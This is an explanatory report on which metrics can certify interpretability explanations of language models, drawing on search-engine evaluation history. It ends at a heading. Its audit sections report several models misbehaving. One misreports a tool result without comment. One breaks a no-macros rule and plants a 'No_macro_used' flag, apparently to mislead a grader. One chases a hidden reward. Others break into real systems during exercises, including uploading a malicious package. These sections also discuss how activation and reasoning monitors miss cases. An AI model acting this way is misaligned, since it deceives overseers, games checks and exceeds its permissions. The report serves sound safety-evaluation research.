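# Which metrics should certify that an interpretability explanation is good enough to rely on

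## Explanations of AI models and the scoring of search engines

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained AI model between its input and its output. As a language model reads a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, at each layer and each position. Nobody sets these numbers by hand or decides what they should mean, so researchers build tools to turn them into explanations that people can read. An explanation describes, in words or a diagram, what some internal part or state of the model represents or does.

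Developers have begun to use explanations when they decide whether a model is safe to release. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that the company used in its audits of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 before their release. Anthropic warns that the tool's explanations can be wrong, and its researchers look for support from independent methods before they fully trust one. Explanations usually come with a score that is meant to show how far to trust them, but whether it does depends on what it measures. Certifying an explanation means showing that it meets a stated standard for a stated use, which is harder than showing that it is better than another explanation.

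Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, have worked since the 1950s on the closely related problem of measuring whether a system finds the documents in a large collection that match a request and leaves out the rest. Most of the scores that interpretability researchers now use for explanations come from that field or closely resemble scores used there.

### What the explanations are

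The most common kind of explanation is a short verbal description of a feature, such as "days of the week". A feature is a single unit or direction in a model's activations that researchers treat as having its own meaning. It may be one neuron or one output of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is trained to split an activation into a few active features out of many thousands. The description is a claim about which texts make the feature fire (take a high value).

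A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour, such as adding two numbers. The explanation is usually a diagram of those components and their connections. Researchers also claim that the rest of the model matters little for that behaviour.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models that produces a passage of text about a single activation. One model turns the activation into text, and the other turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

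To build a probe, researchers first pick a concept, such as whether a statement is true, and then train a small classifier to detect it from a model's activations. In the simplest case, the classifier amounts to one direction in activation space, and the explanation is the claim that this direction represents the concept. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes probing as finding components for given roles, whereas work on features finds roles for given components. The paper cautions that a probe detects a correlation, so the concept it was trained on may not be a variable the model uses.

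### A feature description as a search

A feature description is the easiest of these to score because it already makes a prediction. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, read a description as the claim that a neuron fires on all and only the texts that the description picks out. Soboroff and Awad (2026), in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*, an overview of a long-running yearly evaluation of search systems, describe the goal of a search as retrieving all of the relevant documents and none of the irrelevant ones. The two tasks have the same structure: the description is the query, the texts that fit it are the documents returned, and the texts on which the feature fires are the relevant documents.

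Before computing a score, researchers must decide how high a value counts as firing. Huang and colleagues count anything above zero, while others count only the highest values, such as the top 5 percent. A judge, who may be a person or another AI model, must also decide whether each text fits the description.

In an invented case, a feature's description is "deception". The judge reads ten short passages without seeing the activations and rates each from 0 to 100 for how well it fits the description. A rating of 50 or more counts as a prediction that the feature fires.

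| Passage | Judge's rating | Prediction | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A magician misdirects an audience | 95 | fires | silent |
| A seller hides a car's accident record | 90 | fires | fires |
| A traveller gives a false name at a border | 85 | fires | fires |
| A pupil invents an excuse for late homework | 80 | fires | fires |
| A poker player bluffs | 70 | fires | silent |
| A manager moves this year's loss into next year's books | 40 | silent | fires |
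| A nurse takes a temperature | 15 | silent | silent |
| A family plans a picnic | 10 | silent | silent |
| A recipe for onion soup | 5 | silent | silent |
| A bus timetable | 0 | silent | silent |

Counting the rows gives a two-by-two table of hits and errors.

| | Feature fires | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description predicts firing | 3 true positives | 2 false positives | 5 |
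| Description predicts silence | 1 false negative | 4 true negatives | 5 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 |

(The errors are worth a look before they disappear into a number. The feature stays silent for the magician and the poker player, whose audiences have agreed to play along, and it fires for the manager. "Deception in earnest" would probably describe it better.)

All the basic scores come out of these four cells.

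| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 3 of the 4 firings were predicted | 0.75 |
| Precision | 3 of the 5 predicted firings occur | 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 2 of the 6 silent passages were predicted to fire | 0.33 |
| F1 | 2 × 3 / (2 × 3 + 2 + 1) | 0.67 |
| Intersection over union | 3 / (3 + 2 + 1) | 0.50 |
| Base rate | the feature fires on 4 of the 10 passages | 0.40 |

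F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a description needs both to be high to get a good F1. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of passages where predicted and actual firing both occur, divided by the number where at least one occurs. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025), the source of these definitions, shows that F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so either score determines the other. Neither score depends on the number of true negatives.

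The table depends on the cut at 50. Two further scores avoid choosing a cut by using the whole order of the ratings. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots recall against false positive rate as the cut moves from the top of the list to the bottom. If each passage on which the feature fires is paired with each passage on which it does not, AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the firing passage has the higher rating. There are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs here, and the judge rates the firing passage higher in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 0.79. Random ratings would score about 0.5.

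AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. It can be computed by going down the list and averaging the precision at each passage on which the feature fires. Here those precisions are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/6, which average 0.65. This is lower than the AUROC largely because the magician passage was ranked first, and an error at the top lowers the precision at every step below it. Random ratings on a long list would score roughly the base rate, 0.4 in this case, so an AUPRC is hard to interpret without knowing how often the feature fires.

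The base rate sets that floor and also affects precision. Suppose the feature fires on the same four passages but the silent ones number 600 instead of six, in the same mix. Recall is still 0.75 and the false positive rate is still one third. Precision drops from 0.60 to 3/203, about 0.015, even though the description and the judge are exactly as good as before.

*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) tested descriptions of SAE features in a medical search model on only 30 passages. Five medical experts read the descriptions and passages and rated whether the feature would fire, which it did on 15 passages and did not on the other 15. Their averaged ratings were right on 27 of the 30, with three false negatives and no false positives. This gives a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 1.00, and the researchers report an AUROC of 0.92. That is a good result for these descriptions, which came from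 the 60 features with the highest interpretability scores. But the even split set the base rate at one half, while SAE training pushes features to fire rarely. The test also included very few passages where the feature did not fire. A description that wrongly predicted firing on one in twenty such passages would make no errors on 15 of them nearly half the time. The precision of 1.00 therefore gives little idea of how precise the descriptions would be on ordinary medical text.

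### Why one number is rarely enough, and which way round it goes

A description that is too broad can still have perfect recall, and one that is too narrow can still have perfect precision. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that fires on pets and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "animal" has a recall of 1, since every firing is on an animal, but a precision of only 0.5. "Dog" has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.67. Each therefore ties with the correct description, "pet", on one of the two metrics. Only "pet" has a perfect IoU.

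It is easier to make a description too broad than too narrow, because people tend to look at the texts on which a feature fires and settle on anything they have in common, however general. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), a paper from OpenAI, calls the result an "illusion" of interpretability, with good recall and poor precision, and reports that the problem gets worse as larger autoencoders yield rarer and more specific features. Checking precision also takes more work than checking recall, because it requires finding or writing texts that fit the description and then seeing whether the feature fires on them.

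Precision and recall depend on what is treated as the prediction and what as the truth. In the example above, the description is the prediction and the feature's firing is the truth. One can also treat the feature as a detector and measure how well it finds the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that both framings are in use and that precision in one is recall in the other. For instance, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) takes high recall with low precision as a sign that a neuron represents something broader than the concept under test. With the description as the predictor, the same neuron would have high precision and low recall. F1 and IoU are the same in both framings, but AUROC and AUPRC are not. From here on, this report treats a feature description as the predictor and the feature's firing as the truth. When a probe is used as an alarm, the probe is the predictor and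 the truth is whatever the alarm is meant to catch.

Search metrics suit the other kinds of explanation less well. A text from an NLA makes many claims at once. Search researchers also score generated text, and Soboroff and Awad describe a method in which an assessor lists the facts that a good answer must contain, then checks which of them the text covers, which gives precision and recall. Nobody has such a list for an activation, because what the activation contains is the open question. A circuit diagram is a claim about which parts of the model produce its behavior, and sorting texts into those that fit and those that don't can't test that claim.

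### How search came to be measured

In the 1950s librarians disagreed fiercely about how to index documents. Robertson (2008), in *On the history of evaluation in IR*, recalls that the argument was philosophical at its core, because each classification scheme carried a view of how human knowledge is organised, and that settling it by experiment was a radical idea. Cyril Cleverdon, the librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield in England, ran such an experiment. In the first Cranfield project, experts in four rival schemes indexed the same 18,000 papers and then searched them with 1,200 questions. Each question came from a known paper, and a search succeeded if it returned that paper.

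The four schemes did not differ by much. The one that came last moved to first place after the experimenters changed the layout of its index cards. Critics also complained that the method measured only recall, so an index that returned the entire library for every question would have had a perfect score.

The second project, which ended in 1966, answered that complaint and set the pattern for later evaluations. In *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*, Sanderson (2010) describes how Cleverdon assembled 1,400 documents, most of them short records with a title and an abstract, and asked researchers who had recently published papers to write down the question their paper addressed. Students then checked every document against every question and took any that looked relevant back to the researchers. The result was a test collection, which consists of documents, questions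 and relevance judgments. Anyone could then use it to score a new method without asking people for more judgments.

The two-by-two table comes from the same group of researchers. Cleverdon and a colleague, Keen, printed one with relevant and not relevant across the top and retrieved and not retrieved down the side. From it they derived precision, recall and "fallout", which is the false positive rate. Sanderson says search researchers use fallout far less than the other two. Cleverdon also saw that raising recall tends to lower precision, because a broader query finds more relevant documents but also more irrelevant ones.

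For a long time the collections stayed small because somebody had to read everything in them. That changed when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) in November 1992. NIST sent research groups hundreds of thousands of documents and a set of questions. The groups ran their own systems and sent back ranked lists, and NIST's assessors judged only the documents near the top of those lists, a shortcut known as pooling. Each year's collection then became a shared resource for researchers. In 2025, 73 groups from 23 countries took part in TREC. Most of NIST's assessors are retired intelligence analysts.

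### Ranking and certifying

As Sanderson observes, people mostly use test collections to compare systems, and the scores were developed for that purpose. Cleverdon wanted to know which of four indexes was best, and groups that take part in TREC want to know whose method works better. Ellen Voorhees, who worked on TREC at NIST, says in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that the absolute value of an effectiveness score is "not meaningful" and that only the comparison between systems is.

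One reason is that the score depends on the judge. Voorhees took three independent sets of relevance judgments for 48 TREC questions and scored the competing systems under different combinations of them. The scores changed with the judgments, but the order of the systems hardly did. A strict assessor lowers every system's score, which does no harm when the aim is to rank them. A single explanation has no competitors scored by the same judge, so the judge's strictness can decide whether it passes. In the example of the ten passages, a different judge might hold that conjuring and poker are not deception, since everyone present has agreed to the game. That judge would predict no activation on either passage, and the precision of the description would rise from 0.60 to 1.00. If the safety case required 0.90, the description would fail under the original judgments and pass under the new ones,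 although neither the description nor the model had changed.

Disagreement between human judges also limits how high a score can go. NIST's *Cranfield Tradition*, a set of slides from the conference, uses disagreements between assessors to estimate that a person can reach about 65 percent precision at 65 percent recall when another person's judgments count as the truth. If judges of explanations disagree as much, 0.65 may be the highest score the measurement allows, and a requirement of 0.95 may be impossible to meet in an honest test. A score much higher than 0.65 may be partly due to a judge who shares the habits of whoever wrote the description.

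Voorhees lists the size of the collection and its "generality", the retrieval field's name for the base rate, among the things an absolute score does not account for. Scores from two different TREC collections are not comparable, and even a subset of a collection counts as a different one. This matters little in a contest, where all the systems can run on the same documents, but it is nearly the whole difficulty in certification, because the texts on which someone tests an explanation are never quite the texts on which they will rely on it. By this rule, every certificate rests on a comparison that a search researcher would call invalid, unless a separate argument connects the two sets of texts.

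Even so, Voorhees maintains that laboratory comparisons predict well, and points to many techniques that won on test collections and went on to improve working search engines. Laboratory tests seem to predict which system will do better in actual use, but not how well it will do.

Interpretability researchers have adopted search engines' scores, along with the habit of looking at the order of the scores rather than their size. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by checking whether each one scores a correct description above an incorrect one. The size of the gap does not matter for their purpose. They correctly note that F1 and IoU always produce the same order, so researchers can use either for comparisons. The choice matters a good deal once there is a pass mark. A description with an F1 of 0.80 has an IoU of 0.67, so it would pass a threshold of 0.75 on F1 but fail on IoU.

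A study by Huang and colleagues may be the clearest example of why a high rank does not show that an explanation is good enough to use. They examined GPT-4's descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Each description had a score for how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activity. They sampled 300 neurons from the top 0.6 percent by that score and found a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, so the descriptions missed half of the firings in the test. Among these neurons, the original score had almost no correlation with F1 (−0.1). Huang and colleagues concluded that it would be risky to depend on the descriptions for later tasks.

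Search researchers have mostly been able to accept this, because a slightly worse search engine does little damage and the next contest is a year away. NIST even bars participants from using their results in advertising (*Call for Participation*, 2026). Legal search, however, needs more than rankings. In a lawsuit, a party has to hand over the relevant documents, and it may have to satisfy the other side, or a court, that it has not left many behind. Knowing that its search engine beat eleven others helps that party very little, because it needs an estimate of how much this search, on these documents, has missed. TREC ran a legal search track in six of its years, and the resulting methods are the nearest thing information retrieval has to a certification procedure.

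## Stating the claim and the decision that rests on it

The first step in certifying an explanation is to write one sentence stating what it claims and another stating what somebody will do because of it. Without both, there is no way to tell which score matters or how high it has to be. Usually neither is clear at the start. "This feature represents deception" could mean several things, some much easier to establish than others. The same description could help an auditor choose which transcripts to read first, or it could be part of an argument that a model is safe to release.

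### Four claims

The weakest claim, the firing claim, is that the feature fires when X is present. It concerns only a pattern across texts, but it has two parts. Precision tests whether the feature fires whenever X is present, and recall tests whether it fires only then.

Which half matters depends on the decision. Suppose a safety team uses the deception feature from the ten passages as an alarm. The feature is now used to predict deception, so the description's precision of 0.60 becomes the alarm's recall. A team that relied on the description's recall of 0.75 would think the alarm missed a quarter of the deceptive passages, when it actually missed two fifths.

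The stronger encoding claim is that the activation carries information about X itself, not just about something that usually accompanies X. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to choose a gender for the doctor, and one neuron determines that it chooses the masculine. Suppose that in the available data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. Then "fires on doctors" and "fires on men" describe the neuron equally well, and no score computed on that data can separate them. Yet if the neuron encodes profession, the model is guessing gender from someone's job, and if it encodes gender, its part in the choice is no sign of bias. Telling the two apart requires texts about female doctors or men with other jobs.

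The causal claim is that the model's representation of X produces the behaviour. Knowing what a direction encodes can be a poor guide to what it causes. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes experiments in which pushing the model's activations towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and pushing towards negative emotions made such actions rarer. Few people would have predicted that from the labels. Lee and colleagues also warn that causal claims about features often fail in practice. Changing a feature may alter several behaviours at once, or work on one input and not on a similar one. Several features may each seem to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them.

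The final claim is completeness, that nothing relevant exists beyond what the tool found. An auditor makes this claim, often without noticing, whenever they treat the absence of a bad sign as reassuring. Correct explanations cannot establish it, however many there are, because each one describes something the tool found. The NLAs described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) recover 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations they explain, and a reader of the text cannot tell what is in the rest. Supporting a completeness claim requires an estimate of what the tool missed.

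(The four do not nest perfectly. A feature can drive a behaviour and still have a bad description. The order is roughly one of how much evidence each claim needs.)

### Four uses

The least demanding use of an explanation is as a lead that helps an investigator decide where to look next. An explanation can also corroborate a conclusion that other evidence already supports. It can be used in a monitor, where software reads the activations and flags or blocks something without a person checking each case. The most demanding use is as the main justification for releasing a model.

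| Use | Claim it needs | Costlier error |
|---|---|---|
| Lead for further investigation | The firing claim, roughly true | A miss. A false lead wastes some hours, but nobody follows up a lead that never appears |
| Corroboration of other evidence | The encoding claim, and the causal claim if the conclusion is about why the model acted | A false finding, which makes a wrong conclusion look confirmed |
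| Automatic monitor | The firing claim, with error rates measured on the kind of text the monitor will meet | Usually a miss, though reviewers may stop paying attention after too many false alarms |
| Main ground for release | The completeness claim, and the causal claim for any mechanism the argument relies on | A false all-clear |

The stakes rise from the top of the table to the bottom, but the claims do not become correspondingly stronger. A monitor can rely on a correlation, much as a smoke alarm detects particles rather than fire, but the correlation has to hold on new text. Lee and colleagues cite a "refusal" feature identified on chat-formatted text that failed to carry over to ordinary web text. A high score on chats would have been accurate, but it would not have justified running the monitor on other kinds of text.

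### Leads and checks in Anthropic's audits

Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the NLA text for one such transcript, they found references to Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the prompt's one obvious cue, the word "vodka". When they replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They then looked at five transcripts that each switched to a different language. In all five, the NLA text referred to the eventual language long before the switch, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. This rules out the possibility that the NLA just mentions foreign languages now and then.

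The model seemed to keep inferring that the user was really a speaker of another language. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data.

The researchers used the NLA text as a lead here, and its accuracy hardly mattered once they knew where to look, because they could see the mismatched pairs in the data. Finding the pairs shows that the suspected cause existed, but the direct test of whether they caused the switching would be to retrain the model without them. One success is also not enough to estimate a hit rate, so a team deciding how much time to spend on such leads would want to know how many went nowhere.

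The second, harder case comes from the audit before Opus 4.6's release, when Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored the output of its tools. In one test, the researchers gave it an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. That could be a harmless habit of trusting its own arithmetic or a small act of deception.

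The NLA text suggested the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then went back to that answer. References to deception and to an error appeared only at the position where the model gave the misreported result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy but not planned to deceive. As a check, they used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem, and when it answered, it drew more heavily on its earlier result than on the tool's.

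The graphs are good support for the causal claim about where 491 came from, but much weaker support for the reassuring claim that "it did not plan to deceive." That is a small completeness claim, and it rests on the absence of certain words from the NLA text at earlier positions. The absence is reassuring only to the extent that the NLA would usually have mentioned such a plan if there had been one, and agreement about the arithmetic does not show that it would.

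Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend this order of work in general: use NLAs to generate hypotheses, then test them with methods that take more resources. NLA texts contain false details, so the researchers read them for themes and give more weight to a claim that recurs at several positions.

### Motives, monitors and corroboration

The audit of Claude Mythos Preview examined a task in which the model was told not to use macros. The model used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to true, to its script. According to the NLA text, the model was thinking about a grader and treating the variable as a way to mislead it, though none of this appeared in what the model wrote. The script alone shows that the model broke the rule and denied it, but explaining why it did so requires a causal claim.

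Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a similar claim in a toy setting with Opus 4.6. They asked the model for a random odd number, but a line in its instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the NLA text to mention a penalty instead of a reward and converted the difference into a change in the activations, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. This is decent evidence that the NLA text can capture a motive, but it comes from a different model on a much simpler task.

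Anthropic also monitored Mythos Preview's internal activations across large numbers of training transcripts. *White-Box Interpretability* describes an automatic pipeline that used the 99th percentile to flag transcripts. Reviewers can use a pipeline like this to choose which transcripts to read. This relies only on the claim that bad transcripts are more common near the top of the ranking. Reviewers don't need to know the miss rate as long as nobody treats the unflagged transcripts as cleared.

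The most serious test of corroboration came after four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that the exercises were cut off from the internet. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that the internet was simulated. Anthropic first said that the models appeared to believe this, but its investigators later withdrew the claim as too strong because it relied only on what the models had written.

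Most of the new evidence was behavioural. The investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same tool outputs one at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of them likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised about 1 percent as real. The investigators also used NLAs and a second tool, the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. When the two tools indicated similar concepts, the investigators counted this as meaningful evidence that the activations encoded those concepts. This evidence supports a claim about encoding, but the question was what the model believed. The investigators were suitably cautious and concluded that the interpretability results "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements might not match its internal state.

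The investigators put the most trust in written reasoning and in the models' answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But written reasoning had misled the investigators the first time. Experience with a method is a reason to trust one's reading of it, but it doesn't provide an error rate. The investigators also had more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates from a single AI grader, just as Voorhees preferred comparing search systems to interpreting their scores.

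### What a release decision rests on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment into numbered claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected is very unlikely. This claim rests on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to go wrong, the particular training these models had, and the alignment assessment. A separate claim is that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if such misalignment exists. Findings from explanations presumably enter through the alignment assessment, so they contribute to one of the four supports for the first claim. The company's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) also starts from evidence other than explanations. It concludes overall from the tests under the company's scaling policy that the model does not advance the capability frontier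 beyond Anthropic's most capable model.

Numbering the claims also lets outsiders dispute specific ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluation organisation METR, published a *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Reviewers with this access can check whether a conclusion follows from the reported evidence but cannot repeat the measurements.

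The incidents show why it would be risky to draw a stronger conclusion from an audit that finds nothing. Anthropic acknowledges that its auditing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and says that building tests that represent how a model will behave in use is an open research problem. In its later report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty the incidents had created.

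### How far researchers are willing to rely on explanations

Anthropic's interpretability team now works mainly on safety applications that could be useful within 18 months. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that reading a model's written reasoning may become less effective at catching problems, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. The company already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

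This is a reasonable position even if the monitors miss a lot. Suppose a monitor that reads written reasoning misses 10 percent of bad cases, and one that reads activations misses half. If their misses are unrelated, the pair misses only 5 percent. If the second monitor misses every case the first one misses, it adds nothing. A score for the second monitor alone cannot distinguish these situations, so its developers need to test it on cases the first one missed. They could start with the incident involving Mythos 5, which Anthropic's new monitors of written reasoning failed to flag in testing because they treated the model's talk of a simulation as true.

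Google DeepMind's interpretability team also came to emphasize use, but by a different route. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues argue that researchers should measure progress on concrete tasks, chosen so that success would change their minds about whether they were getting closer to the goal. The team had spent much of 2024 improving SAEs, judging them by how closely they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. The scores improved, but the team could not say how small the reconstruction error needed to be, or what an SAE with a smaller error could be trusted to do. Tasks were more informative. For example, the team had predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly did not.

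Success on a task seems like the right test for leads and monitors, since a lead is good if following it turns up something useful. It is less helpful for a release decision, because a tool can be useful even when its explanation is wrong. The language-switching case would have ended just as well if the NLA had pointed to the faulty training data through a lucky confabulation.

Lee and colleagues go further, arguing that interpretability claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive if interpretability is to count as a form of evaluation. For example, a company might want to use a feature to monitor its coding assistant. To meet this standard, the claim might read: "In coding sessions with this model, the feature fires in at least 90 percent of the sessions where the model reports a test as passed without having run it." The decision might read: "When the feature fires, an engineer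 reads the session before anyone uses the code."

The claim is falsifiable. If the company staged 20 such sessions and the feature fired in 15 or fewer, that would be strong evidence against the claim, because a true rate of 90 percent would produce a result that bad only about 4 times in 100. The claim is predictive if the company writes it down before staging the sessions, and reproducible if another team can stage its own and get a similar rate. It does not cover what the activation encodes or what causes the false reports, and the company does not need to know either to make this decision. The company would also need a limit on false alarms, which depends on how many sessions its engineers can read. If a manager later cites a month without alarms as evidence that the assistant is honest, the decision has changed. The company would then need a new claim and new evidence for it, because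 the assistant may be dishonest about many things besides tests.

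## Choosing a score when the feature is rare

Most features worth monitoring are inactive on nearly all text. A coding assistant may rarely lie about its tests, and SAE training makes features fire rarely regardless of what they represent. When a feature fires rarely, several common scores barely change with false predictions, and they can rank a nearly useless description above a good one.

### Two descriptions of the same feature

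Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 of 1,000,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model reads). Description A correctly predicts 900 of the firings, but also predicts firings on 100 tokens where the feature doesn't fire. Description B correctly predicts all 1,000 firings, but also predicts 20,000 that don't occur. Someone who believed B would expect 21 firings for every one that occurred.

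Errors like B's are easy to make. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" covers every firing, but also every other use of the word.

| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.048 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Intersection over union | 0.82 | 0.048 |
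| Pearson correlation | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy | 0.9998 | 0.98 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Accuracy is the share of all tokens on which the prediction is right. B's accuracy is 98 percent, but a description that predicted no firings at all would reach 99.9 percent.

Balanced accuracy is the usual fix. It averages the accuracy on firing tokens, which is recall, with the accuracy on silent tokens, which is one minus the false positive rate. The description that predicts nothing now gets only 0.5, but B still scores higher than A. A's 100 misses are a tenth of the firings and lower its score by 0.05, while B's 20,000 false predictions are only 2 percent of the silent tokens and lower its score by 0.01. One miss lowers the score as much as 999 false predictions, because there are 999 silent tokens for each firing one. B could make about 100,000 false predictions and still tie with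 A, even though only about one in a hundred of its predictions would be right.

AUROC has the same flaw. When a predictor gives only yes or no, many pairs of tokens tie, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC then equals (1 + recall − false positive rate) / 2, which is the balanced accuracy. Graded ratings give a somewhat different number, but false positives are still counted as a fraction of a huge number of silent tokens.

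B narrows a million tokens to 21,000 without losing a firing, and it is the better description for someone who minds a miss 999 times as much as a false prediction. But that ratio comes from how much silent text happened to be in the collection rather than from anyone's judgment about the two errors, and adding another million silent tokens would roughly double it.

Researchers still use these scores widely. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) examines four common ones, two of them AUROCs. In detection, a language model reads a description and decides which excerpts make the feature fire. In fuzzing, it sees excerpts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) scores the same two tasks by balanced accuracy. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*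 (2026) reports a mean AUROC from up to 50 firing examples and 50 random silent ones per feature, along with results on a harder set of silent examples. B would make about one mistake on 50 random silent tokens.

The score in *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) does not account for the base rate, though it looks safer because it is a harmonic mean, like F1. A judge sees four contexts where the feature is active and four where it is not. The score combines the share of active contexts that fit the description with the share of inactive contexts that the judge correctly rejects. The second share replaces the precision used in F1, which does depend on the base rate. If the error rates of A and B held for whole contexts, B would get a perfect score 92 percent of the time and A 66 percent.

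Switching to F1 would not fix a test like this. With 50 firing and 50 silent tokens, A would have an F1 of about 0.95 and B about 0.99, because there are so few silent tokens for B to get wrong. F1 accounts for a feature's rarity only if the data matches the feature's real frequency or is corrected to match it.

### Eighteen scores and two tests

Earlier studies of neuron descriptions usually picked one or two scores and rarely explained why. Oikarinen and colleagues put 18 scores into one mathematical framework, drawing on 19 studies and adding some standard statistics that nobody had tried. They then deliberately spoiled correct descriptions and checked whether each score went down.

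A correct description comes with a list of the inputs that fit it. In the missing-labels test, the researchers remove a random half of that list, which makes the description too narrow. If the description was perfect, its precision stays at 1 and its recall drops to 0.5. In the extra-labels test, they double the original list by adding random inputs, so recall stays at 1 and precision drops to 0.5. A score passes if it falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90 percent of neurons in both tests. The researchers ran the tests on real neurons in image and language models, and on simulated neurons that follow a concept perfectly and fire on anything from about half of the inputs to one in 10,000.

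These falls are for a simulated neuron that fires on one input in 1,000, the same rate as in the example of A and B.

| Score | Fall with half the labels missing | Fall with the labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 0.0005 | 0.0010 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Intersection over union | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.15 | 0.15 |
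| AUPRC | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If a neuron fires on a fraction p of inputs, doubling the labels lowers balanced accuracy by p / (2(1 − p)), which is 0.056 when p is a tenth and 0.0005 when p is a thousandth. Because this fall shrinks towards zero as the feature gets rarer, balanced accuracy would still fail for rare enough features under a more lenient tolerance than 0.001. F1, by contrast, falls by a third at every firing rate.

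Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and intersection over union pass both tests. Recall, balanced accuracy and AUROC fail because they let descriptions be too broad. Precision lets them be too narrow, as do the versions of balanced accuracy and AUROC that treat the neuron as the predictor, and a score that compares average activation on inputs that fit the description with the average on the rest. Accuracy and Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, fail both tests because they depend mostly on the great majority of inputs, where the concept is absent and the neuron is silent. The results for two other scores were inconclusive.

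Adding random labels is an artificial way to create breadth, so the researchers also tried real broader categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. Balanced accuracy fell for 65 percent of the neurons, which was short of the 90 percent mark but better than none with random labels, perhaps because real categories often contain far more than twice as many images.

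Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity passes, but it is Pearson correlation without subtracting the averages, so it changes when a constant is added to every activation. When the researchers added 1 to every activation of a set of neurons, cosine similarity's score for picking out the right descriptions dropped from 0.90 to 0.04. The added constant need not affect the model's output, since the next layer can cancel it. The researchers therefore recommend Pearson correlation instead.

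They also compared the scores on neurons with known meanings, such as the outputs of an image classifier, by checking whether correct descriptions ranked above incorrect ones. Pearson correlation came first with 0.88, and the next best passing scores were cosine similarity, AUPRC (0.84) and F1 (0.81). Balanced accuracy was close behind F1 at 0.80, probably because most wrong descriptions in that comparison were about something else entirely, and almost any score can reject those. The scores that use actual activation values did better than F1, probably because reducing activations to "fires" or "silent" loses information. Output neurons may also behave differently from those deeper in a model, so the exact order is less reliable than the results of the two tests.

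The failing scores stay popular partly because they take less work to measure. Recall is easier to check than precision, and to measure F1 directly a judge must also read texts that don't activate the feature, nearly all of them irrelevant. Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no study with human raters that had used one of the five passing scores.

### The simulation score
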